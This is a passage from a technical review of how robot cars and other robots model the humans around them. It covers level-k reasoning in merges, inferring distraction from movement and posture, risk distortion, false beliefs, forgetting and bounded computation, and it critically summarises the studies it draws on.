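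A leader-follower planner merges on the assumption that the other driver will give way. This works with a level-1 driver, who gives way anyway, but a level-2 driver expects the robot car to wait and would hit it in 88% of encounters. In a simulation by Tian and colleagues, a leader-follower planner began a dangerous merge in front of a level-2 driver. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise notes that this type of planner needs a reliable model of how the follower responds to a merge.

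Many drivers accommodate a car that moves first. *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (Bansal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work by Sadigh and colleagues in which a robot car planned this way and influenced people in simulated driving. The danger comes from deciding in advance who leads and who follows. *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) considers one solution with the robot car as leader and another with it as follower. Some safety monitors infer a driver's role from the driver's movements.

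Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, argue that equilibrium, leader-follower and level-k planners all require the robot and the other drivers to agree on what kind of reasoning everyone is using, which they have no way to do in real traffic. The paper's planner instead responds to a mix of drivers, only some of whom reason about others.

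### Who decides what level 0 does

Every higher level is built on level 0, and the modeller chooses the level-0 rule. Suppose a level-0 driver stops for any nearby car instead of ignoring its likely movements. In the merging game, a level-1 driver would then expect the other car to wait and would go 88% of the time, while a level-2 driver would give way. Level-1 drivers would be aggressive instead of cautious, even though their depth of reasoning had not changed.

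Driving models start from different rules. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* gives the example of keeping the current speed, while *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) starts from short-sighted drivers. A level of reasoning estimated with one rule therefore can't be compared directly with one estimated with another.

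The estimated share of people at each level also depends on the level-0 rule. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, replaced random choice with simple preferences, such as for the action with the best possible payoff, the best worst case or the fairest outcome. The estimated share of people at level 0 was 32% with random choice, 37% with four such preferences and 58% with a richer set. The new rules also improved predictions for games outside the fitting data, so data can favour one rule over another.

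Some evidence also suggests that people share an idea of what an unreflective, or level-0, player does. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe an experiment by Burchardi and Penczynski in which teammates wrote down their arguments for a move. The level-0 behaviour that more sophisticated players imagined was very similar to what level-0 players actually proposed. But other researchers found that a single level-0 rule and a single set of shares of players at each reasoning level could not explain choices across three different games, so a rule that works in one kind of traffic may fail in another.

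Sarkar and colleagues doubt that drivers would limit themselves to rules as simple as avoiding obstacles. Their level-0 driver does not reason about what the other driver wants, but has a minimum acceptable level of safety and one of two habits, and adapts as the situation develops. An accommodating driver waits whenever some way of waiting is safe enough, and otherwise proceeds. A non-accommodating driver prefers to proceed and waits only if no way of proceeding is safe enough. A level-1 driver rules out safety thresholds that do not fit what the other driver has done. Sarkar and colleagues tested the model on two large datasets of natural driving and concluded that these habits describe level-0 behaviour well. The model does not explain why a driver switches habits, for instance out of impatience, so it is better at describing a switch than at predicting one.

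### Depth of reasoning or preference

A driver who keeps their speed may expect the robot car to yield, or may dislike giving way. The robot needs to infer which, because if it moves decisively, the first kind of driver may brake and the second may speed up.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford could largely rule out preferences as an explanation in their games. The 35 people whose guesses matched levels 1 to 3 guessed precise numbers that followed from self-interest and a particular belief about the partner, and spite or altruism would have produced different numbers. In a merge, by contrast, the robot sees a speed profile that many combinations of preferences and beliefs could produce. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* warns that small changes in reward weights can switch the predicted behaviour from yielding to aggressive merging, so a robot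 that is slightly wrong about what a driver wants could mistake its error for a difference in the driver's level of reasoning.

*An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) models a driver's reasoning level, up to level 2, separately from the driver's selfishness. This allows for a selfish level-1 driver or a considerate level-2 driver, but the robot must infer more from the same few seconds of movement.

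Bansal and colleagues assume that people play an equilibrium, chosen by social norms and personality, rather than reasoning at different levels. Their robot arm shared a small workspace with a partner as both moved objects to their own destinations. The arm gave each equilibrium a probability by multiplying how well it fitted a norm by how well it fitted the partner's behaviour so far. The norm favoured letting whoever had the shortest clear path go first. With simulated partners who were defensive, selfish or norm-following, the arm had fewer than half as many collisions as the best alternative. In a study with human participants, it performed about as well as another person would have. The selfish partner, who expects others to get out of the way, behaves much like a level-2 driver, so good coordination in such a task does not establish which account is right.

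### From laboratory games to traffic

Players in the laboratory games choose once, at the same time, usually from a small table of payoffs. Of the 142 games that Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled, 108 gave each player exactly three options. Drivers adjust their speed continuously and can see each other doing it, so they may not show the same levels of reasoning.

The direct evidence from drivers is thin. Tian and colleagues had only ten people drive against their robot car in a simulator, and the robot classified roughly 60% of them, about six drivers, as level 1. They note that this agrees with laboratory results, but the classification depends on their reward function and static-obstacle rule. A β of 0.8 fit most participants best.

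*Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes* (2022) uses recordings from US 101, a highway in California, and allows reasoning levels between whole numbers. Most drivers' behaviour was consistent with the model in a statistical test of fit. This is encouraging, but a continuous range of levels can fit more kinds of behaviour than two or three fixed levels, and a driver can match a level-k policy without reasoning that way.

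Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, tested a different assumption, the order in which drivers act. They extracted 11,879 interactions from six datasets of real traffic and looked for when each car's speed departed from what the road alone would explain. They counted an interaction as concurrent if all these changes occurred within 400 milliseconds of each other. In one dataset, 59% of 225 merges were concurrent and 37% were sequential. Of 63 merges on German highways, 44% were concurrent and 48% were sequential.

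A planner that always assumes simultaneous moves, or always assumes a leader, would therefore model a large share of merges incorrectly. When cars acted in sequence, the order stayed the same more often than it alternated, which gives the leader-follower model some support. But Li and colleagues found that the second car's change was not always a measurable response to the first. Their method can't show how many steps ahead either driver was thinking.

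Even if drivers have levels of reasoning, a robot can carry its estimate of a driver's level from one situation to another only if that level is stable. Georganas, Healy and Weber distinguish a strict requirement, that a person has the same level in every game, from a weaker one, that people keep the same ranking by level. Wright and Leyton-Brown report that several laboratory studies found levels surprisingly stable, but they also think it reasonable that the structure of a game affects how deeply people reason. For example, a driver might think two steps ahead on an empty road and none in a crowded junction.

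People also learn, which the laboratory studies deliberately prevent. Costa-Gomes and Crawford withheld feedback because repeated play can lead even unsophisticated players to the equilibrium. Most drivers have merged thousands of times, so they are less comparable to people trying an unfamiliar game for the first time. But the driver behind the robot car has probably never met this car and may have little experience of robots, so a model of first responses may suit the encounter better than their driving experience suggests. For pairs that meet repeatedly, Tian and colleagues suggest letting the driver's level change between encounters.

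## Attention and distraction

Equilibrium and level-k models make different assumptions about how far a driver reasons about the robot car, but both assume the driver has noticed it. *Attention*, as a latent state, is whether a person perceives the robot and can respond to it in time. Distraction is too common for a robot to ignore. *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (Tadano, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites observational studies in which 12% to 45% of pedestrians in public places were distracted while walking.

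### Why noise cannot stand in for distraction

In the earlier example, noisy rationality with β = 1 predicted that a driver would continue into a crash only about once in 22,000 encounters. Lowering β raises this probability to at most 50%, at β = 0. The distracted driver in the worked update keeps their speed 90% of the time, which no nonnegative β can produce because the formula never makes a worse action more likely than a better one.

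The distracted driver mistakenly sees the lane as clear, and keeping their speed is the best choice in a clear lane. They may make that choice very reliably, so the robot car can predict them well for the next second or two. A careless driver is harder to predict but may still brake once the danger is obvious.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans perfectly for a simplified scene containing only some of the objects present. The probability that the driver attends to a set of objects C in situation s is

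P(C | s) ∝ exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + H(s, C))

Here π_C is the best plan for the simplified scene, and V(s, π_C) is how well that plan works in the real scene. |C| is the number of objects attended to, and attending to more of them takes more effort. H adds the effect of habits, such as a tendency to overlook ice.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a standard model could imitate such a driver. They simulated 100 trips across a small grid by a driver who tended to ignore ice, then fitted a model that assumes full attention, adjusting its β, its rate of random actions, its discount factor and an added reward for driving on ice. The fitted driver was noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted driver largely avoided one of them. The researchers chose this scenario to make the point, so the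 result shows that adjusting noise and reward can fail to reproduce inattention, but not how often this happens.

Their own method recovered the habits of simulated drivers in traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, but it needed about 12 minutes of driving from each. That might suit a car learning about its own driver. A robot car merging into traffic has only a few seconds to observe an unfamiliar driver, so it needs a cruder representation of that driver's habits.

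### Inferring attention from movement

*Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021) models attention as a hidden variable with two values, attentive and distracted. Its planner steers a simulated robot car through dense traffic and gives every nearby road user one of these values and an intended route. All road users follow their intended routes, but distracted ones keep their current speed regardless of what is in the way, while attentive ones change velocity to avoid collisions.

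The robot infers the label from movement alone. *Simulating Autonomous Driving in Massive Mixed Urban Traffic* (2020), which describes an earlier version of the model, gives the steps. The robot starts with equal probabilities for the two labels. At each time step it predicts the person's next position under each hypothesis θ, observes the actual position p, and calculates

P(p | θ) ∝ exp(−‖p − p̂(θ)‖² / 2σ²)

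where p̂(θ) is the predicted position and σ is the typical size of a prediction error. Bayes' rule then updates the belief.

Suppose that, at each step of the merge, the attentive model predicts that the driver will be half a metre further back than the distracted model does, and that σ is also half a metre. Each time the driver is exactly where the distracted model predicted, the odds of distraction rise by a factor of exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The probability of distraction rises from 50% to 62% after one step and to 82% after three steps, which take one second at the planner's rate.

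When nobody is on a collision course, the models of an attentive and a distracted driver predict the same movement, so the robot car's belief about the driver doesn't change. The car may therefore learn nothing about the driver's attention until it starts to merge, which leaves little time to act on what it learns. It can also edge forward to provoke a response.

The attention label reflects whether someone responds, whatever the reason. An assertive driver who has seen the robot car and refuses to slow will look distracted. This mistake hardly matters for the next second, since assertive and distracted drivers both hold their speed, but sounding the horn might work only on the distracted one. Mistaking a distracted driver for an attentive one is more dangerous. In Cai and Hsu's version, an attentive road user avoids everyone, so a driver who brakes for the car in front seems more attentive,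 even if they haven't noticed the robot car alongside.

There is little direct evidence that the attention variable helps. All the planners that Cai and Hsu compared used it, so their results show the value of other parts of the system, mainly the search algorithm. The 2020 paper reports that removing intention inference from its prediction model raised the average error at a busy crossing in China from 0.64 to 0.96 metres, but it reports no equivalent test for attention.

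### Reading attention from posture

A camera can provide evidence of distraction before any conflict begins. Tadano and colleagues equipped a powered wheelchair to recognise pedestrians who are using a phone. Software locates 33 points on the person's body, measures them relative to the hips and rescales them so that distance from the camera does not affect the result. A random forest, which combines the votes of 300 decision trees, then labels the person attentive or distracted. The right wrist, right elbow and neck influence the label most, which fits the raised forearm and bent head of someone texting.

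The classifier labelled 58 of 61 test images (95.1%) correctly. The paper gives inconsistent counts of the images showing distracted people, so the classifier missed either 1 of 24 distracted people or 2 of 37. With samples this small, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as one in five. The images also came from a public dataset, so the results do not directly measure how well the classifier worked in the experiment.

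In a study by Tadano and colleagues, the robot predicts where a pedestrian will walk over the next four seconds and adds a safety margin around that path. The margin is 0.3 metres for an attentive person and 0.5 metres for a distracted one. Twelve graduate students each walked towards the robot in a corridor 21 times, for 252 trials. In each trial, they walked normally, texted while walking, or switched from one to the other partway. The researchers compared the full system with a robot that used only a laser scanner, and with one that predicted the person's path but always kept the 0.5-metre margin.

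| Average result | Laser scanner only | Prediction, fixed margin | Prediction, margin set by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived smoothness (1–7) | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.89 |
| Perceived predictability (1–7) | 3.69 | 4.01 | 4.48 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | 37.5 | 11.0 | 11.4 |
| Travel time (s) | 16.8 | 17.0 | 16.9 |

Participants found the full system significantly smoother than either alternative. Predictability also differed significantly across the three methods (p = 0.034). The full system also had the highest average ratings for safety, comfort, naturalness, trust and efficiency. The paper's discussion describes its advantage as significant on all seven ratings, but the results section reports significant differences only for smoothness and predictability. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was no lower than with prediction alone, and travel time was the same. But the robot swerved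 slightly further, by an average of 0.36 metres compared with 0.31, and 10 of the 12 participants experienced the larger swerve.

Tadano and colleagues attribute the better ratings to wider margins around distracted people, which they think made the robot's avoidance easier to read. Their settings don't fit this explanation, because the comparison robot kept 0.5 metres from everyone, while the full system's margin was never wider than that and was narrower around people it judged attentive. Something about adjusting the margin may still have helped, but the experiment doesn't isolate what. The researchers also used a statistical test meant for separate groups, although the same 12 people rated every method. The study is modest evidence that people liked the robot better, but it did not test whether the robot was safer.

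### Divided attention

Many distracted people still notice something of what is around them. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, accordingly treat inattention as a matter of degree. Their robot models what a pedestrian believes about its intentions:

P(g | s) = exp(−C(s, g) / λ) / Σ exp(−C(s, g′) / λ)

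Here g is a possible intention of the robot, such as passing on the left, s is the robot's movement so far, and C(s, g) is the cost of that movement if g is the aim. The sum covers all the intentions g′ that the pedestrian considers, and λ measures inattention. The formula is the noisy rationality model with 1/λ in place of β, but it describes how the pedestrian interprets the robot instead of how they choose an action.

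Suppose the cost function assigns the robot's movement a value one unit lower for passing on the left than for passing on the right. A pedestrian with λ = 0.25 is 98% sure that the robot will pass on the left, compared with 73% at λ = 1 and 56% at λ = 4. As λ grows without limit, the pedestrian's confidence approaches 50%. Even then, the pedestrian knows that a robot is coming, so the formula suits someone glancing up from a phone better than a driver who has not seen the robot car at all.

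Goyal and colleagues tested whether *legible* motion, which makes a robot's intention obvious early, still works on distracted people. They did not estimate λ. In the first study, 45 undistracted people walked back and forth along a short hallway, placing stickers at each end, while a robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot. Two signalled which side they would pass on and adapted that choice to the person's movements, and one made no attempt to be legible.

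Both adaptive versions did better than the non-legible robot on measures of participants' movement. People's average acceleration was lower, meaning that they changed speed less abruptly. In an exploratory analysis, a comfortable passing distance was settled 1.6 and 1.2 seconds before the closest approach with the adaptive versions, and 0.3 seconds before it with the non-legible one. Participants also rated the adaptive robots as more competent, at about 5.7 on a nine-point scale compared with 5.1. But when asked how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, they gave similar answers for every version.

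The second study repeated the task with 45 new people and three of the robots. As they walked, the participants listened to a spoken passage and answered questions about it on a phone. They moved more slowly than the first group, at 0.96 metres per second compared with 1.11, and reported about twice the mental demand. Their average acceleration was again lower with one of the adaptive robots than with the non-legible robot, but the reduction with the other adaptive robot was not statistically significant. The passing distance was settled 2.4 and 1.8 seconds ahead with the adaptive robots and 0.8 seconds ahead with the non-legible robot. The questionnaires showed no significant differences between the robots.

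Goyal and colleagues expected legible motion to help more when people were distracted, but found no evidence that it did. They reused the first study's data for the undistracted condition, so the comparison is between two different groups of people. The robot also moved at only 0.33 metres per second and participants met it repeatedly, so they were unlikely to overlook it.

The three representations would classify these participants differently. Cai and Hsu's model would tend to classify them as attentive because they avoided the robot, while Tadano and colleagues' classifier might well label them distracted because they were using phones. On Goyal and colleagues' scale, they would fall somewhere in between. How people respond matters most for the robot car, and a phone in someone's hand is only indirect evidence of that.

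### Looking without seeing

Gaze seems to be a more direct sign of attention than posture. According to *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part I* (2020), a pedestrian who faces a vehicle is likely to have seen it. People rely on the same cue. Pedestrians often make eye contact with a driver before crossing to make sure the driver has seen them (Rasouli and Tsotsos, *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, 2018). In a virtual-reality experiment with automated shuttles, *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) found that eye and head direction helped predict pedestrians' paths, more so when they approached at 45° than at 135°.

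People can look straight at something and fail to notice it, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) reviews the evidence. In the best-known experiment, people counted passes in a ball game while someone in a gorilla costume walked through the scene, and over half missed the gorilla. A later version with eye tracking found that many people who looked directly at the gorilla did not notice it, while others noticed it without looking at it.

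De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite an analysis of British accident data in which crashes where a driver "looked but failed to see" were the third most frequent type. Expectation seems to matter a great deal. A driver scanning for cars may look at a motorcyclist and pull out anyway. One meta-analysis found that drivers take twice as long to detect completely unexpected events as anticipated ones. A driver who does not expect the robot car to change lanes could therefore be facing it and still react late.

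A driver's not looking at something is also weak evidence that they haven't seen it. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) points out that peripheral vision covers more than 95% of the visual field and that gaze reveals very little about what people take in there. *Eyes on the Road* (2026) recorded gaze in urban Indian traffic and found that drivers looked directly at other road users only briefly and infrequently, and monitored traffic mostly through the wider area of central vision around the point of gaze. A robot car that counted drivers as attentive only when they looked directly at it would therefore mistake many attentive drivers for distracted ones.

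A robot should treat gaze and posture as further evidence in its Bayesian update, not as direct measurements of attention. To do this, it would need to know how often attentive and distracted people look at it, and how often each group then responds.

### When attention changes partway

The driver may glance at a phone just as the robot car starts to move. Cai and Hsu's model, like Tian and colleagues' model of reasoning levels, assumes that the person's hidden state stays fixed during an encounter, so earlier evidence of attention counts against new evidence of distraction. Suppose the robot car assigns a 99.9% probability to the driver being attentive, and each steady-speed reading triples the odds of distraction, as in the worked update. Distraction becomes the more likely explanation only after seven readings.

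The robot can avoid this problem by assuming that a driver's state can change. If it assumes a 5% chance per step that an attentive driver becomes distracted, and the same chance of the reverse, distraction becomes more likely than attention after three readings. But the robot can then never be very sure of anyone's state, because its belief in distraction is at least 5% before each new reading, however attentive the driver has been.

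Tadano and colleagues classify each camera image separately, without using earlier images. In trials where people put the phone away partway through, participants said the robot's direction became clear after an initial face-off. In trials where they started texting partway through, some described its avoidance as unsteady or unclear. This method can respond immediately when a person's attention changes, but a single misclassified image can also change the margin the robot keeps.

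Drivers don't look away at random moments either. *Predicting Lane Keeping Behavior of Visually Distracted Drivers Using Inverse Suboptimal Control* (Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues, 2016) models glances as decisions. In the model, a driver looking at a display stops perceiving the car's position and heading in the lane, so their uncertainty grows. The driver weighs this uncertainty against the benefit of finishing the other task and the effort of switching. With data from seven drivers on a public highway, the model predicted both lane position and glance length better than a combination of established models. The drivers only had to keep their lane while doing an artificial number-typing task, and the car controlled its speed automatically, so the study doesn't show when people look away during a merge. It suggests that drivers are more likely to look away when the road seems undemanding,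 as it may just before a robot car moves over.

### The cost of each mistake

Mistaking a distracted driver for an attentive one can cause a crash, while the opposite mistake wastes time. Cai and Hsu's reward function penalises both outcomes. The penalty for a collision at v metres per second is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), or 9,500 at 3 metres per second. The penalty for standing still is 4 per step, or 36 for a three-second wait at three steps per second. With these penalties, going ahead is worth the risk only if the chance of a collision is below 36 / 9,500, or about 0.4%.

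A classifier like Tadano and colleagues' would not be accurate enough for that on its own. Suppose that 12% of drivers are distracted, the low end of the range for pedestrians, and that the classifier misses one distracted driver in 24 and labels two attentive drivers in 37 as distracted. A driver it labels attentive would still have a 0.6% chance of being distracted, or 3.5% if 45% of drivers are distracted. If going ahead would certainly hit a distracted driver, the robot car should wait even at 0.6%.

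Movement can supply the missing evidence. In the worked update, an attentive driver was seven times as likely to slow as a distracted one. Suppose posture and slowing are independent evidence. At the lower rate, a driver who looks attentive and then slows has less than a 0.1% chance of being distracted, so the robot car can go. At the higher rate, the chance is about 0.5%, so the car should wait for more evidence.

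In Tadano and colleagues' corridor, a wrong label changes the margin by only 20 centimetres, and the robot still steers around the person. Treating everyone as distracted, with a fixed 0.5-metre margin, did not measurably slow the robot there. In dense traffic, the same policy means planning as if nobody will ever make room, and the robot car could get stuck like the overcautious cars that Dragan described. Long waits also raise the risk that a planner will accept. Under Cai and Hsu's reward function, a minute at a standstill carries a penalty of 720 before discounting, so a planner that expected to wait that long would accept up to a 7.6% chance of the same collision to avoid the wait.

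## False beliefs, short memory and distorted judgement of risk

A driver can watch the robot car closely and still hold their speed by mistake. Noisy rationality models such mistakes as random. When a driver misjudges gaps by a few metres in either direction, the errors tend to cancel over many merges, so the robot can infer the driver's intent from the average. But if the driver always overestimates gaps by five metres, the errors don't cancel. As it observes more merges, a robot that assumes random errors will become more certain of a false explanation, such as that the driver likes to follow closely.

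A robot can predict people's systematic errors only if its model of them includes the cause. Chan and colleagues simulate many biases, but roboticists have studied a few causes in more detail, including how people judge risk.

### Risk and delay

Suppose you can have $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100. If the reward is simply money, noisy rationality can't predict this, because it never favours the worse option. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, use this choice to argue that robots need a better model of risk. They take one from behavioural economics, *cumulative prospect theory*, in which people distort both rewards and probabilities:

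v(R) = R^a for gains, and −λ · (−R)^b for losses

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

Here v(R) is how much a reward R matters to the person. When a and b are below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and when λ is above 1, losses matter more than equal gains. The weight w(p) replaces the probability p. When c is below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Gains and losses each have their own c. If an action has several possible outcomes, w applies to the cumulative probabilities of the ranked outcomes, such as the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The distorted total then replaces the action's value in the noisy-rationality formula.

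If a = 1 and c = 0.6, the 80% chance counts as about 60%, so the gamble seems worth only $78. But a person who judges probabilities correctly will also prefer the $100 if a is below about 0.85, so a single choice can't show which distortion is responsible.

In the merge, a driver might see giving way as a certain loss of 1, and holding their speed as a 10% chance of losing 10, which has the same expected loss. With b = 0.8 and undistorted probabilities, the driver holds their speed, because losing 10 feels only 6.3 times as bad as losing 1. If b stays at 0.8 but c is 0.6, the driver treats the 10% chance as about 19% and gives way. Prospect theory can therefore describe both assertive and cautious drivers, and the robot car needs data to predict which one it will meet.

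Kwon and colleagues first surveyed 30 people online, asking them to imagine facing a yellow traffic light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost them a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them late and bring a different fine. The chance of the light turning red was either 95%, which made stopping the better choice, or 5%, which made accelerating better. The researchers also varied how much participants knew about the odds and whether they had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide.

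Most participants stopped in every condition, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red. They weren't choosing carelessly, since they picked the better option in 93% of trials where it was better by a wide margin. The researchers fitted both models to the answers and compared predicted with actual choices using the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where lower means a closer match. The risk-aware model fit better, scoring −5.7 against −3.3 for the noisily rational model. Its advantage came from the 5% condition, and the models did about equally well at 95%.

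The paper is motivated by the danger of a driver speeding up to beat the light while a robot car turns across their path. The participants were too cautious instead, and the researchers tested reckless drivers only in simulation. Some participants may also have disliked running red lights for reasons other than the fines.

In a second task, people chose which of two cup towers to build with a robot arm. The stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. The unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Most of the 50 people who answered online chose the stable tower. The risk-aware model matched their choices much better, scoring −8.7 against −1.3 (lower is better). However, it had six parameters to fit a split between two options, so a close match is not surprising.

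Ten people then built towers with a real robot arm. After ten practice trials, each built one tower with a robot that used the risk-aware model and one with a robot that used noisy rationality. Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy-rational robot predicted the unstable one and often reached for the same cup as the person. With the risk-aware robot, people finished significantly sooner and the arm travelled a significantly shorter distance. Participants also rated the risk-aware robot as more efficient, though their preference for working with it fell just short of significance. A robot that always predicted the stable tower would have had the same advantage, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the value of predicting people correctly than for prospect theory.

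Delay can also distort choices. In *hyperbolic discounting*, a person divides a reward's value by 1 + g·t, where t is the delay and g is their impatience. If g = 1, they choose a doughnut worth 6 now over a healthy meal worth 10 one step later, because the delay reduces the meal's value to 5. Five steps earlier, they would have preferred the meal, valuing it at 1.43 and the doughnut at 1. Ordinary discounting can't produce this reversal because it keeps the ratio between the two values constant.

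Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, imagine a self-driving car taking such a person to a restaurant. On the shortest route, the passenger would take control to stop for a doughnut, so the car proposes a slightly longer route that avoids the shop. The passenger accepts if overriding the car is more trouble than the detour. In simulation, an AI with a model of the person's bias could steer them towards better decisions this way. A driver who meant to let the next car in may similarly change their mind when it arrives.

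### False beliefs about the world

The driver may be acting reasonably on a false belief. They may think the robot car is drifting and will soon straighten up, or that their brakes will work as well as usual on a wet road.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such beliefs from actions. They assume that people are noisily rational, but that they calculate the value of an action with their own idea of what it will do:

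Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)], with s′ drawn from T̂(s′ | s, a)

T̂ is what the person believes the transition rule T to be, and the rest is the usual calculation of an action's value. Standard methods assume that T̂ equals T and look for the rewards that best explain the person's actions. Reddy and colleagues instead set tasks with known rewards and look for the T̂ that best explains the actions.

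With only one task, many false beliefs explain a person's behaviour equally well. If someone keeps steering away from a target, the robot could conclude that they expect every action to lead straight to it. The researchers therefore use several targets. They can also restrict the inferred beliefs, T̂, to ones close to reality, such as expecting one button to do what another really does.

In simulation, the method correctly identified a user who thought objects stop moving as soon as you stop pushing them. Another simulated user had mixed up the buttons for moving around a grid. A standard method learned the wrong rewards from this user's actions, but accurate ones when given the recovered T̂. A method that tried to learn rewards and beliefs together did much worse.

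Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds without help, across nine landing sites. Their actions best fit a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did, as though they underestimated gravity. The researchers built an assistant that worked out where the player expected each input to take the craft, then fired the thrusters that would actually take it there.

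Players landed much more often with the assistant and crashed much less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. But the craft also flew 30% more slowly on average, which may make landing easier whatever the player believes. Reddy and colleagues did not independently measure the players' beliefs, and they note that someone could know the real physics and still plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

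In the merge, T̂ includes what the driver expects the robot car to do. The robot car can't watch the same driver through 45 merges, but it could keep a short list of likely misunderstandings and update the probability it assigns to each. A fixed T̂ would still poorly describe a driver who realises halfway through that the car is not drifting.

A planner can also reduce the harm from false beliefs without identifying them. *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty* (Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati, 2022) describes a planner that generates instructions for people who may confuse one situation with another. Its model includes how likely each confusion is and how likely the person is to stop and check. Confusing two locations that look alike does harm only if they require different actions, because the person may then do the wrong thing or lose time checking.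 The planner may therefore choose instructions that would be slightly worse for someone who makes no mistakes but that less often require different actions at look-alike locations. A robot car could similarly favour a position at the edge of its lane that is safe whether the human driver interprets it as a merge or a drift.

### Forgetting

A driver who checked the next lane a few seconds ago may no longer remember where the robot car was. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model someone who forgets observations but otherwise reasons well. At each step, the person forgets each stored sighting of an important object with probability θ. They form a belief from whatever remains and usually choose the best action for someone with that belief and that memory.

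The researchers simulated this person in a T-shaped maze, where an object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T leads to the reward. With perfect memory (θ = 0), the person looks once and goes to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, they look several times before leaving. This helps because they have only a 22% chance (0.6³) of remembering one sighting for three steps, but a 52% chance of remembering at least one of three such sightings. At θ = 0.7, the person sometimes turns back to look again, and at θ = 1 they skip the room and guess.

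An observer sees these actions but not the memories behind them. Zhu and colleagues estimate the memories and θ together with a *nested particle filter*, which keeps a set of candidate values of θ and a set of simulated memories for each one. At every step, the filter makes the simulated memories decay at their candidate rates and calculates what someone with each memory would believe. It then gives more weight to the memories and rates that made the person's action likely. An exact calculation would have to consider every sequence of lost memories, and the amount of computation would grow faster than exponentially with time. The computation for each filter update grows only linearly with the length of the history.

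In tests with 11 forgetting rates, the error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. After 100 steps, the average error was below 0.01. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the filter's estimates included 0.6 as a plausible value for a while, because the two rates often lead to the same actions.

All the test users were simulations that forgot exactly as the filter assumed, and the filter had a correct model of the maze. The results show that the filter can find the right forgetting rate when everything else in the model is right. Real drivers may forget in bursts, or remember a car but misremember where it is.

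### Limits on computation

Some people have all the relevant information but not enough time to think it through. Noisy rationality does not account for this, because the probability of an action depends on its value, however hard that value is to work out. It therefore predicts that a person is as likely to choose a good route that takes a long search to find as an equally good one that is obvious.

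Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of thinking as a latent state. They assume that the person runs some planning procedure for b steps and then acts on the result:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) · P(a | s, b), summed over budgets b

The robot has to simulate the person's planning at every budget, but it can often do this in a single run. Many planning procedures are *anytime algorithms*, which can stop after any step and still give an answer. A run of 20 steps therefore also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets, so computing the whole sum takes about as long as computing its last term.

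When simulated agents looked 1 to 20 moves ahead in mazes, the budget model predicted 44% of their actions correctly, compared with 20% for noisy rationality. The researchers had used the budget model to generate those actions, which gave it a large advantage.

The gains on human data were much smaller. In one dataset, people described one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about the partner, much like a reasoning level. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for noisy rationality. When they grouped games by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for a model that varied a different setting of the same search.

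The inferred budgets were larger for stronger chess players, for games against stronger opponents and for games with more time per move, as we would expect if they measured how much people think. A driver with a small budget might look one second ahead, see no collision and hold their speed, then brake only when the collision is less than a second away. A robot car could mistake the late braking for a change of mind.

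### Willingness to adapt

People also revise their plans in response to the robot, often based on its last few actions. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, describe this with the *Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model*. In their example, a person and a robot turn a table to carry it through a door. The robot prefers to face the door because this gives its sensor a clear view, but the person prefers the opposite arrangement. At each step, the person uses only the last few steps to judge which plan the robot has mostly followed, then switches to it with probability α, their *adaptability*. Otherwise they keep their own plan.

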